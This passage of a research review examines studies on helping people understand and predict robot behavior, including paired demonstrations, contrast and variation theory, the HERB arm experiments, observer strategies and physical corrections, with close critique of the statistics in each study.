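A fixed lesson continues even if the observer has not understood it. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) added questions to check whether people were keeping up. Their lessons follow the same order of features, and each demonstration within a lesson adds one piece of information. For example, one demonstration might show a lower limit on the robot's penalty for crossing mud, and the next an upper limit. People then predict the robot's route on a new map. Those who get it wrong see the correct route, then an extra demonstration of the point they missed, and then more questions until they get one right.

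The program keeps a large collection of possible beliefs about the weights and updates how likely the observer is to hold each one. In the earlier method, a demonstration removed every set of weights that did not fit it, as if the observer had understood it perfectly. Here, beliefs that don't fit become less likely but can stay in the collection. If the observer later predicts a four-step detour around a single patch, the program can infer that they still overestimate the weight on mud and use that to choose the next demonstration.

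The program makes the extra demonstrations as visually simple as it can, so that people can concentrate on one point. The questions contain distracting clutter and look as different as possible from the demonstrations. This is a good way to limit distractions while people learn and still check whether the lesson carries over to other maps, though the study did not test this choice separately.

The study compared three versions of the lesson, with 68 people in each. One group saw only demonstrations, a second also got questions and corrections, and a third got the extra demonstrations and questions as well. The researchers measured how far the reward of each predicted route fell short of the best possible reward. The average shortfall was 0.42 with demonstrations alone, 0.29 with questions and corrections, and 0.24 with the full version. Only the 43 percent reduction between the first and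 last was significant. All three groups had the same median number of demonstrations and questions, so the benefit did not come simply from more material.

Most of the difference came from the harder of two tasks, in which a skateboard makes moving easier but the robot first has to fetch it. The shortfall in that task fell from 0.62 to 0.33. People did fairly well in the delivery task without the questions, so the three-weight lesson may need only a few. But in the skateboard task, people who got only questions and corrections rated the lesson less usable than those who got no questions, and several wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. People's ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ between the versions, so a designer who relied on those ratings alone would have missed the improvement.

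### Showing a route the robot would not take

Booth told MIT News that people need negative examples "to understand what the robot is not," and that such examples are very rare in research on human-robot interaction. In a lesson about trade-offs, a foil can serve as the negative example. A designer might show the delivery robot taking a four-step detour around a single patch and explain that the robot would never do this.

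Research on teaching with mistakes suggests that the benefit will be small. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 results from 42 papers that compared studying someone else's mistakes with studying correct examples or solving problems. The average effect was statistically significant but weak, at 0.136 (on a scale that reads much like d). Mistakes helped more when learners had to explain what was wrong or were given an explanation.

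A simple comparison of two groups would need about 850 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of this size. Narayan's study of wrong robot routes was much smaller and could easily have missed it.

An unexplained foil can also do harm. An observer who mistakes the four-step detour for the robot's real behavior will conclude that a patch is equivalent to at least four steps, when it is equivalent to three. The wrong route therefore needs a label for as long as it is on the screen. The explanation can be a question, such as "What would the robot lose by going this way?" The observer must then work out that the detour adds four steps and avoids only one patch. Stating that a patch is equivalent to three steps would also explain the mistake, but it would leave the observer nothing to find out from the remaining pairs.

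As with any foil, the most useful wrong route is one the observer expects. If an observer has just predicted a route incorrectly, the designer can use that prediction as the wrong route by leaving it on the map and drawing the robot's real route beside it.

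## What studies with people and robots have found

Nobody has tried the delivery robot's lesson on real observers. The closest experiments taught people how a robot arm or a simulated car moves, and the earliest tested whether people can learn this just by watching.

### Getting used to a robot arm

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, showed people 13 videos of HERB, a two-armed robot, reaching for a bottle that stood in a different place on the table each time. Before and after watching, people picked which of three movements they expected HERB to make in each of six situations. Two situations came from the videos, two changed the arm's starting position or added an obstacle, and two put the bottle somewhere new.

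HERB's planning program looks for the movement with the lowest cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. In the first experiment, the program assigned the same cost to moving any joint. The 25 participants picked HERB's real movement 62 percent of the time before the videos and 77 percent afterward. They did not improve when the bottle was somewhere new, although they rated themselves as better at predicting HERB in new situations.

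In the second experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa penalized HERB more for moving its wrist and less for moving its shoulder. The arm then swung more from the shoulder, the opposite of how people reach for things. Another 24 participants started at 34 percent correct, about chance, and reached only 48 percent. When the natural movement was one of the three options, more of them still chose it (48 percent) than the real one (43 percent).

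The two versions of HERB have different exchange rates between wrist movement and shoulder movement, so their movements toward the same bottle are a two-reward pair. Participants in the second experiment saw some of these pairs in the tests, but nobody told them which movement was HERB's. The videos they learned from showed only one version. According to variation theory, people will struggle to notice an exchange rate that never varies. The result is weak evidence for the theory, because people may just find a strange movement harder to learn than a natural one.

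More videos didn't help when Dragan and Srinivasa repeated the second experiment with 21 and 29 positions of the bottle. People who saw 29 did worse than those who saw 13. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people who see many examples may form a more general but less accurate idea of how the robot moves, but they don't rule out chance. This gives designers a reason to doubt that more demonstrations of the same kind will help when observers fail to understand the first dozen.

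In a final experiment, 16 people stood next to the real HERB, as close as they thought was safe. After watching the videos, they stood about seven inches closer, and half of them were now too close. People who watch a robot can evidently become more confident than their knowledge of it justifies.

### Correct and incorrect movements side by side

*Varying How We Teach* (Horter, Glassman and colleagues, 2023) adapted this experiment to test contrast. The researchers programmed a different robot arm to move in three ways. One was a natural movement from the same kind of planner that HERB used. The other two turned the joints one after another, one from the wrist to the shoulder and the other from the shoulder to the wrist. Participants had to learn to recognize the wrist-first movement, which the researchers expected to be the hardest to predict.

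The study ran online with three groups:

- The baseline group got no teaching.
- The familiarization group watched 14 videos of the arm moving wrist-first, each to a different target.
- The contrast group watched seven pairs of videos. Each pair showed the wrist-first and shoulder-first movements to the same target side by side, with the wrist-first one marked as correct.

Everyone then answered six questions. Each question showed all three movements between the same two positions, and participants had to pick the correct one. The table shows the results for the two groups that were taught. The percentages are from the paper, and the counts are inferred from them.

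| Teaching | Settings from the videos | New settings | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 correct movements | 57.1% (24 of 42) | 50.0% (42 of 84) | 52.4% (66 of 126) |
| 7 correct movements, each beside an incorrect one | 65.8% (25 of 38) | 72.4% (55 of 76) | 70.2% (80 of 114) |

The baseline group got 2.0 percent right, much less than the 33 percent expected from guessing. They chose the natural movement 89.9 percent of the time, so they had a definite but wrong expectation. Most of the improvement came from seeing the correct movement at all, since familiarization alone raised accuracy by about 50 percentage points. Contrast was associated with another 18 points, even though that group saw the correct movement half as many times.

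### How strong the result is

Horter and colleagues call their study preliminary. The difference between the two taught groups is statistically significant for the four questions with new settings (p = 0.01) but not for all six questions together (p = 0.08). Both p-values are one-sided, so only results in favor of contrast count as evidence of a difference. The two-sided values are about 0.02 and 0.16. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers predicted that contrast would help, but teaching methods can also do harm, as comparing solutions did for some algebra beginners.

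The difference of 18 points is also very imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published test, runs from about 7 points worse with contrast to 43 points better. The effect is about d = 0.45, and a study would need nearly 80 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that size.

The test behind the significant result for new settings also appears to count each person twice. Comparing one score per person across 40 people gives 38 degrees of freedom (the number of independent scores minus the number of group averages). Horter and colleagues report 78, which implies 80 scores, or two per person, probably one for new starting positions and one for new targets. Someone who has understood the movement will tend to do well on both, so the two scores are not independent. If they were uncorrelated, the two-sided p-value would stay at about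 0.02. It would rise to about 0.06 with a correlation of 0.5, and to about 0.10 with a perfect correlation.

Horter and colleagues also conclude that contrast helps especially in new settings. The advantage was 22 points in new settings and 9 points in settings from the videos, but they did not test the difference between these two advantages. That difference could easily be due to chance, because each person answered only two questions about the settings from the videos.

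The reported numbers also contain some errors. The text lists 19 people in the familiarization group and 21 in the contrast group, but the percentages fit only if those numbers are swapped. For example, 19 people answering six questions give 114 answers, and no whole number of correct answers out of 114 makes 52.4 percent. The baseline percentages fit 99 answers, although 18 people should have given 108. These errors barely affect the comparison between the taught groups.

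A more serious concern is that the contrast group had already seen one of the wrong answers. Every question included a shoulder-first movement, and this group had watched seven of those next to the correct movement, while the familiarization group had seen none. Someone who knew only that the natural movement was wrong, and guessed between the other two, would get 50 percent right, which is close to the familiarization group's score. Horter and colleagues do not report which wrong answers people chose, so it is unclear whether the familiarization group was guessing in this way.

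The contrast group may have learned something useful, as variation theory would predict, or they may have learned only to distinguish these two movements. A better test would include a movement that neither group had seen, such as one that starts at the elbow.

The study also doesn't show which part of the contrast lesson helped. The contrast group saw an incorrect movement on the same screen as the correct one. No group saw the same two movements one after the other, so the benefit could come from the extra information about the incorrect movement, from showing the movements together, or from both.

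The two movements in each pair are close to a minimal pair, since they have the same start and target and only the order of the joints is reversed. But the pair contains no trade-off. The wrist-first arm would follow its fixed rule however far it had to move, so there is no point, such as a four-step detour, at which it would change its behavior and from which an observer could infer how much it values one thing against another. The study therefore supports showing people what a robot does not do, but it provides little evidence about whether pairs can teach a robot's trade-offs.

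### From the robot arm to the highway

Horter, Booth and Gadiraju (2024), in *Helping People Predict Agent Behaviors by Operationalizing the Variation Theory of Learning*, extended the work to a robot arm that picks up and places objects and to simulated highway driving. They report evidence that variation theory can help people identify a given agent's behavior in new settings. They describe this identification task as an intermediate step toward testing whether people can predict new behavior.

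Identifying a robot's movement is usually easier than predicting it. Someone shown three routes on a map may recognize the delivery robot's because the other two look wrong. There are no alternatives to rule out when someone has to draw the route on an empty map, or when a pedestrian wants to know which way the robot is about to turn. The 2023 arm study also tested identification, since people chose among finished movements. Lee and colleagues set a harder task by asking people to predict the robot's path.

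The thesis *Getting In Your Robot's Head* follows up the arm study with a self-driving car and compares several steps of variation theory. Its results for contrast are much less favorable than the arm study's. People who learned from contrast alone predicted the car's behavior least accurately overall, even compared with people who had only familiarization. Generalization worked best for scenarios people had not seen, where predictions were 9 percent more accurate than with familiarization. Combining the steps also helped, mainly in scenarios people had trained on.

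The conflict with the arm study has several possible explanations. The arm study's test may have favored contrast by reusing one of the incorrect movements. Driving may also require more varied examples, because a car's priorities show only when the traffic forces a choice, while an arm that starts with its wrist does so in every video. Watching a second car in the same traffic leaves less time to watch the first one in different traffic. Or one of the two results may be due to chance.

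If the driving result holds up, it favors two-setting pairs over two-reward pairs for someone who works with a single robot, because a two-setting pair keeps the policy the same. But the support would be indirect, because varied driving situations are not necessarily minimal pairs. Ten traffic scenes may teach people a lot even if no two of them differ in only one respect.

Contrast also produced the highest trust in the car, at 65.9 percent, but the lowest accuracy. Similarly, people moved closer to HERB's arm than was safe.

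### Observers who copy the nearest example

The calculations for choosing demonstrations assume that observers infer a reward and then work out what it implies. An observer could instead recall the most similar situation they have seen and expect the robot to do the same thing. This strategy, called imitation, requires no idea of what the robot is trying to achieve.

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, tested which strategy people use. They showed 147 people examples of a program's decisions and asked them to predict nine more. For some people, the program chose drug treatments for simulated HIV patients based on six blood measurements, with the medical names disguised. For others, it moved around a grid of colored tiles, and each color had its own reward. They selected the examples using either Brown and Niekum's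 set cover method, which suits people who infer rewards, or a method designed for people who imitate.

In the medical task, 78 percent of people described some form of imitation, such as looking for the patient whose chart was most similar. Only one person described anything like inferring a reward. People got 45 percent of predictions right with the examples chosen for imitators and 33 percent with those chosen by set cover. Guessing would give 25 percent. The layout may have contributed to the difference, because the imitation examples appeared as separate situations and the others as short sequences.

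In the grid task, 27 percent of participants described inferring a reward, 15 percent described imitation, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. Accuracy did not depend on the choice of examples, but it varied with people's strategies. Those who described inferring a reward got 66 percent of their predictions right, compared with 27 percent for those who described imitation. This is only a correlation among 31 people, and more careful participants may have been more likely both to think about the program's goals and to answer correctly.

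Mud and steps are more like colored tiles than blood measurements, so observers of the delivery robot have a reasonable chance of thinking about rewards. But some will probably imitate, and a minimal pair could mislead them. Suppose an observer has seen the robot go around one patch of mud when the detour was two steps and through it when the detour was four. The next map has three patches in a row and a four-step detour. Someone who has inferred that a patch is at least as bad as two steps will reason that three patches are at least as bad as six steps and correctly predict that the robot will go around. Someone who imitates may remember that the robot didn't take the last four-step detour and predict that it will go straight through.

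Minimal pairs are especially hard for an imitator because the two examples look almost the same but the robot does opposite things in them. A designer could use the map with three patches to test which strategy an observer is using. If the observer answers wrong, a useful next pair would keep the detour at four steps and change the number of patches, to show that the robot's choice doesn't depend only on the length of the detour.

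Telling people what to pay attention to may not be enough to prevent this kind of mistake. Lage and colleagues told participants in the grid task that the program responded only to the colors of the tiles, but some still thought it was heading for the center of the screen. Selection methods do not yet account for this finding. For example, *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) tracks a user's beliefs about the program's reward, but an imitator may have no such beliefs.

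### Corrections that change one weight

People also create comparisons when they correct a robot. When someone pushes a robot's arm onto a new path, the robot can compare the trajectory it planned with the one the person seems to want. The two trajectories are rarely a minimal pair, because a push usually changes several features.

Bajcsy and colleagues' 2018 method, in which the robot revises only the weight of the feature that changed the most, is one way to deal with this. The robot applies this rule after each push:

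new weight = old weight + (learning rate × change in that feature)

According to the abstract in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), the method's advantage over revising every weight at once was greatest in tasks that required changing several features.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) describes the method in more detail and includes a simulation in which a robot carries a cup of coffee. The simulated person wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it toward their body as well. When the robot revised every weight, it also learned to bring the cup closer to the person, who then had to undo this. The person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 timesteps when it revised every weight, compared with 3.56 when it revised one at a time. When the simulated person made perfect corrections, the two methods did equally well.

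The weight on path length stays fixed in this simulation, like the weight on steps in the earlier calculations. So when the robot revises the weight on height, it learns how much farther the person would want it to travel to keep the cup low.

The results show that a robot can benefit from attributing a messy difference to a single cause. Whether people do something similar when they watch a robot is unknown. If they attribute a changed route to the most visible change, a two-setting pair should make the wall the most noticeable difference between its maps. A rule like this can also fail, because the robot will revise the wrong weight if the person pushing the cup pulls it toward their body more than they lower it.

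The experiments on corrections also leave out the step that paired demonstrations are meant to help with, which is working out what the robot is trading off. In another experiment in the 2021 paper, ten people corrected a real robot arm that had the wrong objective. The researchers chose the correct objective and showed participants the desired behavior, so participants did not have to do this before deciding how to correct the arm.

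More recent work lets people explain their corrections to a robot. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues describe physical corrections as ambiguous in intent, so their system, QuickLAP, combines them with what the person says. A language model uses the person's words to estimate which reward features matter and how the preferences should shift. A designer could also use words to help people interpret the robot, by adding a short caption to a pair of demonstrations, such as "Only the length of the detour has changed." The caption would tell observers which feature to watch without giving them the exchange rate between that feature and others.

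### Making the difference visible

An experiment on labeling text provides some evidence that pointing out the difference helps. Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories*, built a tool called Mocha for people who train a program to sort sentences into categories. The program learns simple rules from the person's labels, such as that a review containing "delicious" or "good" is about the product. Mocha then uses the language model GPT-4o to change the original sentence as little as possible so that it still fits the rule but belongs in another category. For example, "Breakfast was delicious" might become "Breakfast was good but overpriced," which is mostly about the price.

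Eighteen people used three versions of the tool for 25 minutes each. One version generated new sentences without variation theory. The other two used variation theory, but one displayed the sentences as ordinary text, while the other displayed the changed words in black and the unchanged words in gray.

When the sentences based on variation theory appeared as ordinary text, people took about as long to label a batch as they did with the first version, and they had trouble spotting what had changed. With the highlighting, they labeled batches significantly faster (p < 0.0001) and felt they learned more about the data. They labeled about 85 items on average, compared with about 70 in each of the other versions. They reported the same mental effort in all three.

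The program also learned from the new sentences. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds, rose for 16 of the 18 participants, and the average rose from 0.52 to 0.72. But the researchers compared a program trained only on the original sentences with one trained on both sets. The second program had more data, so the improvement does not show that examples based on variation theory are better than the same number of other examples.

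Faster reading also doesn't show better understanding. Participants tended to skip the gray words when they read aloud, which must account for some of the time they saved. Skipping is harmless if the person has just read the original sentence, but it could be a problem on a robot's map. An observer who looks only at a brightly colored wall may not notice the mud behind it, and then the change in the robot's route will make no sense. It may be safer to let observers study the whole first map and highlight the wall only when the second map appears.

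The result is still relevant because sentences that differ in one phrase are about as close to minimal pairs as text allows. If people have trouble finding the difference between two short sentences, they could have at least as much trouble with two maps, so designers can't assume that a difference will stand out just because it is the only one.

### Pairs that isolate a single trade-off

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people learn more from pairs of trajectories that isolate one trade-off than from pairs that differ in several ways, though it would be easy to miss a small or very recent one.

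Merker and colleagues isolated single features, as did Ngui and colleagues, but the learner in both studies was a program. Lee and colleagues' comparison of similar and dissimilar scenes is still the closest test with people observing a robot.

Researchers could build a first version of the missing experiment from existing methods. Dragan and Srinivasa's two versions of HERB weight wrist movement against shoulder movement differently, and Horter and colleagues' display shows two movements toward the same target side by side. One group could see HERB's two movements in that display, and another could see them one at a time. The test would need at least one movement from a third set of weights, so that nobody could do well just by remembering which of the two movements was wrong.
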